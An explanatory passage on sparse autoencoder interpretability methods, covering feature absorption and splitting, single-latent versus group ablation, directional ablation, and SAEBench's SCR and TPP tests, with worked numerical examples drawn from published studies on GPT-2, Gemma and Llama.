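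The design also has drawbacks. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the reconstruction preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, compared with at least 99.6% for the other designs. Zeroing the activations scores 0% on this scale. Automatic labels predicted a group's activity with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the other designs. One group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which is hard to describe in a short label.

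None of these absorption scores involves an ablation, but the paper reports a related test on Mistral-7B. Each prompt repeated a sentence that named a weekday, stopping just before the second mention of the day, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on".

Removing the weekday group's eight decoder directions from the activation at "Monday" lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing the directions of control groups left it at 88% or more. The model was therefore using information in the weekday directions, but half of the original probability remained without them.

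### What a low score means for a single ablation

Suppose an autoencoder has a low mean absorption score of 0.05 and a tester is about to zero its "starts with S" latent. Because the score is averaged over letters, it can be low even when absorption is severe for one of them. If all 26 letters counted equally, complete absorption for one letter and none for the others would give a score of about 0.04. Chanin and colleagues found wide variation between letters, so the tester needs the score for S.

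A low score also applies to all of a letter's general latents together, so if the letter has split, as L did, the score doesn't show what zeroing only one of them would do.

With a minimum share of 0.4, a word can score 0 even when zeroing the general latents has no effect. This happens if the general latents are inactive and the error term contains the information about the letter, or if many latents each contribute a little of that information and their combined share is below the minimum. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee high recall.

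The score is most useful when the tester calculates it for the specific words and latent being tested, and also records the error term's component along p. If the general latent supplies nearly all of a · p on a word, zeroing that latent will remove nearly all of the letter direction at that layer. If the model still gives the right letter, absorption at that layer is an unlikely reason, and the tester should check the other explanations in the previous section.

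## Languages, topics and sentence roles: the same failure beyond spelling

First letters suit ablation tests unusually well, but most labels name something less precise, such as a language, a topic or a name's role in a sentence. Researchers have also ablated well-labelled latents for these and often found the behaviour largely intact, though this alone doesn't establish absorption. For the word "short", Chanin and colleagues showed that the general latent didn't activate, that a narrower latent added the general latent's direction, and that the model's answer depended on what the narrower latent added. None of the experiments below shows all three, and several suggest a different cause.

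### The order of two names

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They described each prompt by three attributes: the answer, the repeated name, and the order of the names (whether the answer comes first or second in the opening clause).

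They trained autoencoders on activations from these prompts at many points in the model, including the query vector of an attention head in layer 10. This vector determines which earlier tokens the head reads from. For it, the autoencoders typically used ten or more latents to represent the order of the names. Each latent fired on a small, mostly separate group of prompts that shared the same order but had nothing else recognisable in common.

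Makelov and colleagues called this over-splitting. As in feature splitting, several latents divide up one property, but no short label describes these groups of prompts, whereas the two L latents in Gemma Scope covered lowercase and capital letters. It also differs from absorption, because no general latent covered most of the cases and missed a few. Zeroing a latent changes the activation only on prompts where that latent fires, so if ten latents divide the "answer first" prompts equally, zeroing one affects only a tenth of them.

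A training run might produce such groups by chance. To test this, Makelov and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on the same prompts with different random seeds, and autoencoders trained on different sets of prompts. In both comparisons, the latents for the order were more similar than chance would predict, so neither the seed nor the choice of prompts fully explains the split.

Makelov and colleagues also built an artificial case in which using many latents gives a lower loss than using two. Each example was either μ or −μ plus random noise in 100 dimensions, where μ is a fixed vector of length 2, long enough to tell the two groups apart more than 95% of the time. Autoencoders with only two latents learned one latent per group when the sparsity coefficient was between about 1 and 3. But an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, whose directions they drew at random from a scaled copy of the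 data, had a lower loss than the ideal two-latent solution at every coefficient they tried. Trained autoencoders with many latents also learned solutions that used many of them.

The noise probably explains this. Its squared length averages 100, compared with 4 for μ, so two latents along μ and −μ leave nearly all of each example unreconstructed. A latent that matches some of the noise reduces the error more, and if its direction also has a component along μ, it fires more often on one group than on the other. Unlike absorption, this mechanism doesn't require one feature to be nested inside another. It is only a possible mechanism for GPT-2, and Shi and colleagues caution that theoretical failures of this general kind need not occur in every trained autoencoder.

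### How many latents an edit needs

Makelov and colleagues also measured how many latents they had to change to reverse an attribute. For comparison, they computed directions from labelled prompts. The direction for "answer first" is the average activation over prompts with that order, minus the average over all prompts. Subtracting it and adding the direction for "answer second" changes the order with a single swap. These supervised edits agreed with the effect of replacing the whole activation in more than 80% of cases. (For the repeated name, leaving the activation alone often agreed nearly as well, so that part of the test could show little.)

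For each prompt, an algorithm chose which autoencoder latents to remove and which to add. With autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts, editing two to six latents could change the order, though less reliably than using the supervised directions. With autoencoders trained on general web text, changing the order often required editing 32 or more latents, and in some places editing 32 had no clear effect.

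Editing 32 latents is a very large change for these autoencoders. Most had only 2 to 12 latents active on ordinary text, so the edit could replace almost everything they represented, and some edits nearly did. When an edit that large fails, the missing information is probably in the error term, which the edit leaves in place. The general-text autoencoders also reconstructed activations poorly in many places, and Makelov and colleagues had not tuned them thoroughly. The result is therefore evidence that information was spread over many latents and that reconstruction was incomplete, but it doesn't show that any latent had absorbed another's cases.

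Sometimes a property that the model uses has hardly any latents. The same attention head represents both the answer and the repeated name, and ablating either one changed the difference between the two names' logits by about 0.5. The autoencoders learned a matching latent for almost every name when it was the answer. They never learned more than 22 such latents for the repeated name, although the data contained 216 names and Makelov and colleagues tried a wide range of training settings.

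The directions for the answer were slightly longer than those for the repeated name. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the answer's direction from the activations before training, the autoencoders learned more latents for the repeated name. They called this effect of the longer directions occlusion. A tester looking for a latent labelled "the repeated name is John" could easily find none and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent this information.

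### Latents for individual names

In a later study of the same task, *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) ablated the latents directly. Munigety trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 Small's activations at the final token of each prompt and found latents that fired strongly when a particular name was the answer. Before any ablation, the correct name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by an average of 3.73. Ablating one of these latents reduced that difference by about 0.7, roughly a fifth. Ablating fifteen together still left the correct name ahead on 98% of prompts.

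The 98% figure may exaggerate the apparent extreme redundancy, because accuracy can stay high even when the correct name's lead falls a lot. The fifteen latents may also respond to different names. If so, most of them are inactive on any one prompt, and ablating all fifteen removes little more than ablating the one or two that are active.

Munigety's other results suggest that the name information extends beyond these fifteen latents. They explained 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole autoencoder, although variance doesn't show which part of an activation the model uses. Latents that were more selective for one name tended to have smaller ablation effects (correlation −0.56).

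When Munigety changed the names or the wording of the prompts, the ablation effects fell substantially, even where the latents fired as before. Absorption alone can't explain that drop, because an absorbed latent fires weakly or not at all. Information spread over several latents, or a second route through the model, fits these results better.

### French and its neighbours

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents that respond to one language. They ran sentences translated into ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each latent for each language by taking its average activation on that language and subtracting the mean of its averages on the other nine. A latent that averages 20 on French and 2 across the other languages would score 18 for French. For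 most languages, one latent scored far above the rest, but for some, the second-highest latent also scored high.

Deng and colleagues then removed the latents' decoder directions from the activations, using directional ablation rather than zero-ablation. They measured the damage as the rise in cross-entropy loss, which increases when the model gives the actual next word a lower probability. Removing the two highest-scoring directions for a language raised the loss on text in that language much more than on text in others.

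They also removed the top two French directions separately and together. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum, and on Japanese all the effects were close to zero. Deng and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated the test with Spanish and Thai latents and in the two larger models. Their conclusion that any language's latents work together in this way is too broad, because the extra loss appeared only in some layers and they tested the latents of only three languages.

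The surplus suggests that each French direction can partly compensate when the other is removed, although the same pattern could appear if the model's loss rises faster as damage accumulates. The surplus isn't evidence of absorption, because directional ablation would also remove anything that a narrow latent for one French word wrote to the general French direction. The experiment therefore can't show whether the general latent had missed that word.

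In layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish, so the label "French" is too narrow for it. This shared latent and a latent for French alone could be a parent and child like those in the toy models that showed absorption, but a completely absorbed parent would not activate on French. This one was active enough on French to rank second, so the evidence in these layers favours two latents that jointly represent French over complete absorption. The shared latent may still fail to activate on individual French words, which an average over whole sentences can't reveal.

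In another experiment, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences ending in a noun and replaced the noun with its translation. After a Spanish opening, the French latent fired more weakly on a French noun than it did on the noun alone, and the Spanish latent fired more strongly. This could be partial absorption, with the Spanish latent taking over some of the French direction, but a simpler explanation is that the Spanish context made the model represent the noun as less French. Measuring the activation's component along a French probe direction would help to decide between the two. Absorption would weaken the French latent but leave that component about the same, whereas a real change in the model's representation would lower the component too.

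### English

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) selected language latents without using translated text. For each language, it took 100 sentences and 100 sequences of random tokens, kept the latents that fired at least once in every sentence, and discarded those that also fired at least once in every random sequence. This typically left fewer than five latents per language.

They then applied directional ablation to the top two latents for each language in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For languages such as Portuguese and German, this substantially raised the loss on text in that language and had little effect on text in other languages, especially in later layers. For English, it had almost no effect in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest this is "possibly" because information about English is mixed with general concepts and spread over many latents. A separate signal that a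 text is in English may also be of little use in models trained mostly on English.

Another possible explanation is the selection method. Wong and colleagues drew the random tokens uniformly from the model's vocabulary, which presumably contains many English words and word fragments. A latent that responds to English could therefore fire at least once in every random sequence, and the filter would discard it as not specific to any language. The latents that passed the filter were poor candidates, since even the top English one had an average activation close to zero on English text. The latents not assigned to any language were also more active on English than on the other languages, which is consistent with both explanations.

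Directional ablation removes the chosen directions even where their latents are inactive, so the small effect means that the model made little use of those two directions for English. It doesn't show that English has a general latent with missing cases. To test whether the representation is distributed, an experimenter could compute an English direction from labelled text, remove it, and compare the damage with that from removing the two latents' directions. A large effect from the labelled direction alone would mean that the model has a usable English signal that the selected latents don't capture.

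For languages, the example closest to absorption is Bricken and colleagues' "Arabic script" latent, because another Arabic latent fired where it failed to. But this doesn't show whether the other latent adds the direction that the "Arabic script" latent normally adds.

### Professions

An experiment on topics needs a broad latent, a list of its cases and a behaviour that depends on the topic. Existing studies usually lack at least one of these. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, nearly met all three requirements for professions and categories of product reviews. They trained a linear probe for each category, such as "nurse", ranked the latents by their contribution to the probe, and zeroed up to 50 of the top ones. With a good autoencoder, this should make the "nurse" probe less accurate without affecting the probes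 for other professions.

Zeroing sets of latents did produce such selective damage, and TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders did better than the standard design. But the test measured the probe's accuracy, not how the language model used the profession. The probe also read the autoencoder's output directly, so no later layers could compensate for the ablation.

Karvonen and colleagues kept adding latents until they saw statistically significant differences between autoencoders, so the large sets don't show that each profession is spread over dozens of latents. They found that larger models needed larger sets to reveal these differences, and they describe the right number as an open problem. The results could reflect splitting, absorption or a distributed representation, and a test that always ablates the whole set together can't distinguish them.

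### A field of biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, ablated a single topic latent and measured the effect on the model's answers. They wanted to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma chat models, which they tested on a multiple-choice benchmark. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for gemma-2b-it.

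Their main example was latent 9163 in layer 9, which fires on text about evolution, natural selection and mutation. In a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the latent fired mainly on option A, the correct answer. They then changed its activation wherever it fired.

| New value of the latent | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (zero-ablation) | A keeps a probability above 0.99 |
| Down to −5 | Very little change |
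| −10 to −15 | A starts to fall and C rises |
| About −18 to −20 | C has a probability above 0.99 |

Setting the latent to −20 subtracts (f + 20) times its decoder direction, where f is its activation, whereas zero-ablation subtracts f times that direction. Even at 10.88, the strongest activation that Farrell and colleagues recorded for this latent, the edit is nearly three times as large as zero-ablation. It also leaves a strong negative component that the latent could never produce itself. The change of answer is therefore closer to steering than to removing the latent's contribution.

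In a control experiment, Farrell and colleagues used biology latents to decide where to intervene, but edited the activation along the decoder directions of randomly chosen latents. This removed much less of the knowledge in gemma-2-2b-it, but in gemma-2b-it, the model with latent 9163, random directions worked as well as the biology latents' own. Some of the effect in that model may therefore come from disrupting the activation whenever a biology latent fires, whatever direction the edit uses.

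Latent 9163 fired on the correct answer, so a silent general latent doesn't explain why zero-ablation failed. Other latents may have carried the same information, the model may not have depended on this one, or a probability above 0.99 may have hidden a small loss. The label also describes something different from what was tested. A latent could be excellent at detecting that a text is about evolution and still have little to do with recalling a particular fact about bats.

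Setting 10 to 20 latents to negative values together removed a significant share of the knowledge from gemma-2-2b-it. Farrell and colleagues don't identify which other latents supported the answer when they zeroed latent 9163, so that result also has several possible explanations. Karvonen and colleagues later adapted the method for SAEBench. Their score is the lowest biology accuracy found across several settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%. It measures how selectively an autoencoder can remove the knowledge, but not how that knowledge is divided among latents.

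Later methods also select sets of latents. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) ranks latents by their activation on hazardous text after discarding those that fire often on a comparison text. *CRISP* (2025) selects latents in several layers and trains the model itself to suppress them. When such a set works, we can't tell from that result whether it contains a general latent and its absorbing latents or many latents that each detect a different part of biology.

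### Countries, pictures and news

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) groups latents that fire together and ablates each group as a unit. Some groups correspond to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as a country's currency or a word's first letter. After the first-letter group was ablated, the model could still extract other letters from the word. This is roughly the reverse of the "short" case, because the ablation damaged a specific relation while a more general ability to pick out letters survived. This result is evidence that a group can be the right unit to ablate, but not that one latent in the group had absorbed another's cases.

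In image generators, *SAEmnesia* (2025) examined latents for objects such as rabbits and buildings. With ordinary training, the latent that best matched an object fired on only some of the image patches showing it, and fired inconsistently across the generation steps. *SAEmnesia* interprets this as feature splitting, but absorption would leave similar gaps, and a map of where one latent fires can't distinguish the two. When training included object labels, the best single latent identified the 20 objects about as well as all the latents together. The gaps therefore depend at least partly on how the autoencoder was trained, and don't show that the image generator lacks a unified representation of a rabbit.

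The evidence is even weaker for news topics. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) treats individual latents as "topic atoms" and merges them into broader topics. On this view, there is no reason to expect a single latent for sport, and a narrow label such as "tennis results" would be normal. But the paper evaluates how coherent and varied the merged topics are. It doesn't test whether a narrower latent preserves the model's behaviour when a general topic latent is ablated.

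Such an experiment would be harder to interpret than the spelling test. Suppose a model must name the topic of a headline about tennis, the "sport" latent is inactive, and zeroing a "tennis" latent makes the model fail. The tennis latent may have been writing the general sport direction, which would be absorption. Or later layers may have derived "sport" from the information that the headline was about tennis. Chanin and colleagues' projection control can distinguish these possibilities by testing whether the failure depends on the tennis latent's component along a "sport" probe direction.

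## Finding the group and ablating it together

When several latents each cover some of a concept's cases, a tester can find them all and zero them in the same run. Group ablation, as this is called, can show that a set of latents matters even when no single member does. The tester has to decide which latents belong in the set, and check whether the damage is specific to the concept or would follow from zeroing any equally active set.

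### Latents that fire apart and latents that fire together

Some latents divide a concept by firing on separate inputs, as the lowercase and capital L latents in Gemma Scope do. Suppose 60 of 100 L-words are lowercase and 40 are capitalised, and zeroing whichever latent fires on a word lowers the output measure by 2. Averaged over the 100 words, zeroing the lowercase latent changes the measure by −1.2, zeroing the capital latent by −0.8, and zeroing both by −2.0. The effects would add exactly for any measure, including accuracy, because only one of the two latents is active on each word, so zeroing both makes the same edit to that word as zeroing the active one alone.

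*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* explains that split latents tend to overlap little because heavy overlap would make many of them fire at once, which conflicts with the sparsity constraint. Full absorption also fits this pattern, since the general S latent does not fire on "short" and the "short" latent does not fire on other S-words.

Other latents fire on the same inputs. The same paper calls a set of latents that tend to activate together a feature family, and its members may represent different aspects of one concept or several related concepts. Ablating one of these latents can leave the model's answer unchanged because the others still support it. Suppose the correct letter has a logit of 8.5, with 3 from each of two latents and 2.5 from everything else, and its strongest rival stays at 4.5. Ablating either latent alone leaves the correct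 letter ahead at 5.5, but ablating both drops it to 2.5, below the rival.

| Latents zeroed | Lead of the correct letter | Answer | Loss, if only these two letters are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | Right | 0.02 |
| Either one | 1 | Right | 0.31 |
| Both | −2 | Wrong | 2.13 |

Zeroing either latent alone lowers the logit by 3, and zeroing both lowers it by 6, so the effects on the logit add. Accuracy stays at 100% when either latent alone is zeroed but falls to 0% when both are. The loss rises by about 0.30 for each latent alone and by 2.11 for both, more than three times the sum of the single effects. A joint rise in loss that exceeds this sum, like the one Deng and colleagues found for French in some layers, can therefore occur even if the latents' contributions to the logits add.

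In a real model the logits may not add either, because later layers are nonlinear and may compensate for some of the damage. Even the effects of removing two parts of one latent's contribution may not add up to the effect of removing the whole. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) took the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects and split each one's contribution into a part along one dominant direction of the activations and a part at right angles to it. In Pythia-1.4B, the loss increases from removing whole contributions one latent at a time totaled 2.68, and those from removing each part separately totaled 2.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding totals were 0.83 and 0.73.

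For two latents, the tester can calculate the interaction on each input:

interaction = effect of zeroing both − (effect of zeroing the first + effect of zeroing the second)

If only one latent fires at the edited positions, the interaction is exactly zero. If both fire, a nonzero interaction in the logits is better evidence of backup than one in the loss or accuracy. Partial absorption produces both cases, because the general latent fires alone on most words and with an absorbing latent on the rest.

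### Collecting candidates

The k-sparse probing described earlier suits split concepts, where a second latent may cover a large share of the cases. For professions, Karvonen and colleagues ranked latents by their average contribution to a probe, which they calculated as

score = (d_j · p) × (mean activation on the concept's inputs − mean activation on other inputs)

The subtraction removes latents that fire equally on everything.

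Both methods tend to select latents that cover many cases, so they can easily miss an absorbing latent. In the units used earlier for "short", latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction and an activation of 5. If "short" is the only one of 500 S-words on which it fires, its mean activation on those words is 0.01 and its score is 0.0012. A general latent that has a cosine of 0.6, has an activation of 1 on 80% of S-words and doesn't fire on any other words scores 0.48, 400 times as high. Adding latent 1085 to the probe would raise recall by only 0.002, far too little to pass the 0.03 threshold for a gain in F1.

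A tester who stopped there and zeroed the resulting group would find that the model could still spell "short". To find the absorbing latents, the tester needs to run the word-by-word search described earlier on the words that the general latents miss.

Gradients give another ranking, based on the model's output instead of a probe. Attribution patching estimates the effect of zeroing a latent as

effect ≈ −f_j × ∂m/∂f_j

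where m is the output measure. The method uses a single gradient, where integrated gradients use an average along a path. Marks and colleagues found these estimates accurate in most places, but too low in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream. They switched to integrated gradients with ten steps, which was more accurate there. This matters for spelling, since the first-letter tests use early layers. The choice of measure matters too: if m is a probability already close to 1, two latents that back each other up can both receive scores near zero.

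### Grouping by hand

Researchers also group latents by reading their descriptions and looking at their connections. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues did this in attribution graphs, which show how active latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Their latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers.

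One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". In the simplified graph, each box stands for a group of similar latents. Groups for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote other groups that supply each word's first letter in the right position, and these promote a group labelled "say DAG". The full graph is far too large to read. Pruning typically removed about nine tenths of the nodes and lost 20% of the behaviour explained, but could still leave hundreds of nodes.

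Drawing a box around latents in such a graph adds the claim that they play a similar role. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by perturbing latents in the model, and the results were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. To test a particular box, one could zero the whole group and then each half separately. If the label is right, both halves should affect the same behaviour, though perhaps by different amounts.

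Manual grouping is slow. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, estimates that an experienced researcher needs about two hours per prompt. Birardi's method groups latents by how they respond to related prompts that vary the context around a concept. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a later paper on the method, points out that automatic labels are often not tested by intervention.

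*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* asks a language model to group latents using their descriptions. By automated measures, these groups were as interpretable as ones made by people. In 97 of 100 prompts where the model needs an intermediate fact before it can name a capital, the method recovered a group for that fact. This is good evidence that descriptions are enough to find prominent groups, but weaker evidence that the groups are complete, because an absorbing latent's description may not mention the broader feature.

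### Growing the set

Once the candidates are ranked, the tester can zero the top one, then the top two, five, ten and so on, measuring the behaviour each time. These tests should use different words from those used to rank the latents. Otherwise, ablating the set may work only because the tester picked latents that happened to matter on those particular words.

The tester also has to measure behaviour that should survive. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines ideal removal of a concept c from a classifier M. The edited classifier M′ should satisfy

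M′(x) ≠ M(x) whenever M(x) = c

M′(x) = M(x) whenever M(x) ≠ c

If a group ablation fails the first condition, that suggests the group is incomplete. If it fails the second, that suggests the group isn't isolated. Enlarging the group usually helps with the first problem but worsens the second. The same paper found that individual units often respond to several concepts with overlapping ranges of activation. Its method therefore suppresses activations more strongly in ranges specific to the target concept and more gently in ranges shared with other concepts, instead of setting everything to zero.

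A random control measures how much damage comes from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen latents. The random latents must be about as active as the ones in the group. In an autoencoder with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80, nine latents drawn without matching for activity would average only 0.01 active latents per token. Zeroing them would change nothing on about 99% of tokens, so almost any group whose ablation has an effect would look good by comparison.

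A matched control can still remove a shorter vector from the activation than the group does, because the group's decoder directions may be more similar to each other. Suppose nine latents each have an activation of 1 and a decoder direction of length 1. If the directions are at right angles, the latents together add a vector of length 3. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, as latents for related concepts might, the length is about 6.7. The tester should also report the length of the removed vector, or compare the ablation with subtracting a random vector of the same length.

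### SHIFT

The best-known success of group ablation is SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues introduced to stop a classifier from relying on information it shouldn't use. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

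The researchers used attribution to find 67 latents, in several parts of the model, that contributed to the classifier's decisions. They read examples for each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then zeroed those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

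| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents zeroed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents zeroed by measured effect on gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed by measured effect on gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

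Chance accuracy for gender is 50%, so the ablation removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on it. Choosing latents by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them using gender labels, which suggests that the examples were a good guide to what these latents did as a group. The result doesn't show that each of the 55 labels was right, or that all 55 latents were necessary.

Marks and colleagues also tested groups by keeping a set of latents and replacing everything else with its average. On subject-verb agreement, keeping fewer than 100 nodes (latents and error terms at particular positions) recovered most of the model's performance, but removing only a few of those nodes destroyed it. A small group whose removal breaks a behaviour may therefore be only one essential part of what produces it.

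### Two automated tests

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into two tests for SAEBench, which both measure how zeroing a set of latents affects probes.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) keeps the setup of SHIFT but uses several pairs of professions, and pairs of product categories in which sentiment plays the part of gender. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

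SCR = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

Here A is the accuracy for the intended property, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on that property. On this scale the original SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) is the test on professions and product categories described earlier. Its score is

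TPP = mean drop for the targeted class − mean drop for the other classes

The paper's formula subtracts the accuracy before ablation from the accuracy after it, which would make good results negative. High scores are described as good in the text, so drops must count as positive. Suppose zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 points and the others' by 2. The score is 18. If all the probes lost 20 points, the score would be 0 because the set wouldn't be isolated. If the dentist probe lost 2 points and the others none, the score would be 2 because the set would be far from complete.

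Karvonen and colleagues chose zero-ablation because steering is too weak a test of whether a set of latents is complete. Steering a few important latents strongly can change a model's behaviour even when many others carry the same concept, whereas zeroing those few leaves the others in place. Zeroing every relevant latent can still leave some of the concept behind, because both tests add the error term back.

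They tried sets of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents and used 20 for their main results because a person could still inspect that many. The differences between autoencoder designs were consistent for sets of 5 to 50 latents but not at 500, which they consider too many for human analysis.

Wider autoencoders generally did worse. When the width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, SCR scores at a fixed set size fell for most designs, while the Matryoshka design usually improved. Among Gemma Scope autoencoders with up to a million latents, both SCR and TPP scores were lower at larger widths. The decline persisted over a range of set sizes, so it doesn't seem to be entirely due to a fixed set making up a smaller fraction of a wider autoencoder. In that comparison, the standard ReLU design improved with width, though its scores were the lowest of any design. Karvonen and colleagues suspect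 splitting or absorption, either of which would spread a concept over more latents, so that a set of 20 would miss more of it.

The scores are better evidence about sets of latents than about their labels. In the earlier paper, Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to discard latents whose activating examples didn't fit the concept. Scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, so which autoencoders did well depended little on whether the latents looked relevant.

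Autoencoders trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights scored higher on TPP than those trained on the real model, so a high TPP score doesn't require a trained language model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing scores across these models, because the probes on the random model started from a much lower accuracy. On SCR, the autoencoders for the trained model scored clearly higher, as expected.

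### Nine latents for an in-context task

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measured how group ablation affected Gemma 2 2B's answers, using autoencoders with about 65,000 latents at layer 12. In one task, each prompt defined labels for sets of trigger words. For example, "produce" and "smell" together might mean "find". The model was then given a new list that mixed those words with distractors and had to give the label. The labels were arbitrary, so the model couldn't rely on the words' usual meanings.

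The researchers chose latents that were active at the final token both on at least 90% of examples and on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the prompt families. They tested only examples the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. As a control, they zeroed 20 random sets of latents of the same size, with similar activation frequency and strength.

| Task and autoencoder design | Latents zeroed | Accuracy afterwards | Mean accuracy with random sets |
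|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for trigger words, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Rules about invented categories, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| Rules about invented categories, ReLU | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| Copying from earlier in the prompt, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

The nine TopK latents clearly matter for the trigger-word task. The effect was weakest for copying with a ReLU autoencoder, where ablation lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, only 2.6 points more than ablating the random sets did. That difference is statistically reliable, but the model could still do the task almost every time. The number of latents ablated did not reliably predict the size of the effect. Ablating 78 ReLU latents impaired rule-following much less than ablating 20 Matryoshka latents.

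These autoencoders may still have latents for copying, despite the weak result. The selection rule required a latent to fire on nearly every prompt, so it would have excluded a group whose members each covered only some of the words. The ablation also acted only at the final token, and Guo and colleagues found many latents whose whole effect came from earlier positions.

Even the strongest result has a problem with isolation. For TopK, the trigger-word set has nine latents and the copying set has five. The paper gives their overlap as 0.40, measured as shared latents divided by all distinct latents in the two sets, so four of the five copying latents are also in the trigger-word set. A label such as "matches trigger words to labels" would be too narrow for these four. They may support something both tasks need, such as finding and reusing information from earlier in the prompt.

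### Groups that remove only part of a behaviour

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied a much rarer behaviour. They steered Llama 3.3 70B towards an irrelevant topic while it answered a question. In 3.8% of responses, the model started again with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer. It never corrected itself this way without steering.

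To find latents that might be responsible for self-correction, the researchers compared the model's activations on matched and mismatched question-answer pairs. Zeroing the resulting 26 latents during steering lowered the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, or from roughly 185 to 137 successes in about 4,900 responses per condition. When they instead zeroed random latents with similar activity, the rate was 4.2%, a rise within the margin of error. On 20 new questions from other subjects, zeroing the chosen latents reduced the rate by 30–45% from a baseline of 5.0%.

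The group therefore contributes to self-correction, but nearly three quarters of the behaviour remained on the original questions. One likely reason is that the model can also read the irrelevant text it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model such text as the start of its answer, it corrected itself in 7.0–13.5% of cases. The selection method may also have missed relevant latents, because it selected latents that differed between matched and mismatched answers rather than latents active during self-correction.

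The group was hard to label as well. McKenzie and colleagues first called its members "off-topic detectors", but about half had little preference for off-topic text or responded more strongly to on-topic text. Zeroing only the latents that preferred off-topic text lowered the rate about as much as zeroing only the others. The team switched to the looser name "self-correction-associated latents", which describes the group's effect rather than what each member detects.

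Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, encountered a conflict between completeness and isolation in a network trained on recordings from mouse visual cortex. When they zeroed latents associated with SST cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, the accuracy of decoding that cell type fell from 0.73 to 0.56, while decoding of another type, VIP, was unaffected. They attribute the remaining SST accuracy to latents that carry information about both types. Adding those latents to the group might remove the rest of the SST information, but it would probably damage VIP decoding too.

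### Removing the direction instead

Absorbing latents create the same conflict, which directional ablation avoids. For a direction p of length 1, the edited activation is

a′ = a − (a · p)p

In the toy model with full absorption, f₁ is the parent's direction and f₂ the child's. The table shows what each edit leaves.

| Edit | Parent alone (f₁) | Parent and child (f₁ + f₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the general latent | nothing | f₁ + f₂ |
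| Zero the absorbing latent | f₁ | nothing |
| Zero both | nothing | nothing |
| Remove the direction f₁ | nothing | f₂ |

Only directional ablation removes the parent everywhere and spares the child. Zeroing both latents is complete but not isolated.

The toy result depends on knowing f₁ exactly and on f₁ being orthogonal to f₂, and neither is safe to assume in a real model. If the probe direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction the model uses, removing it still leaves 19% (1 − 0.9²) of the signal along the model's direction. If an unrelated feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the probe direction, the edit also removes 9% of that feature's squared length. Deng and colleagues saw a similar side effect when a direction they removed for French was also used for Spanish.

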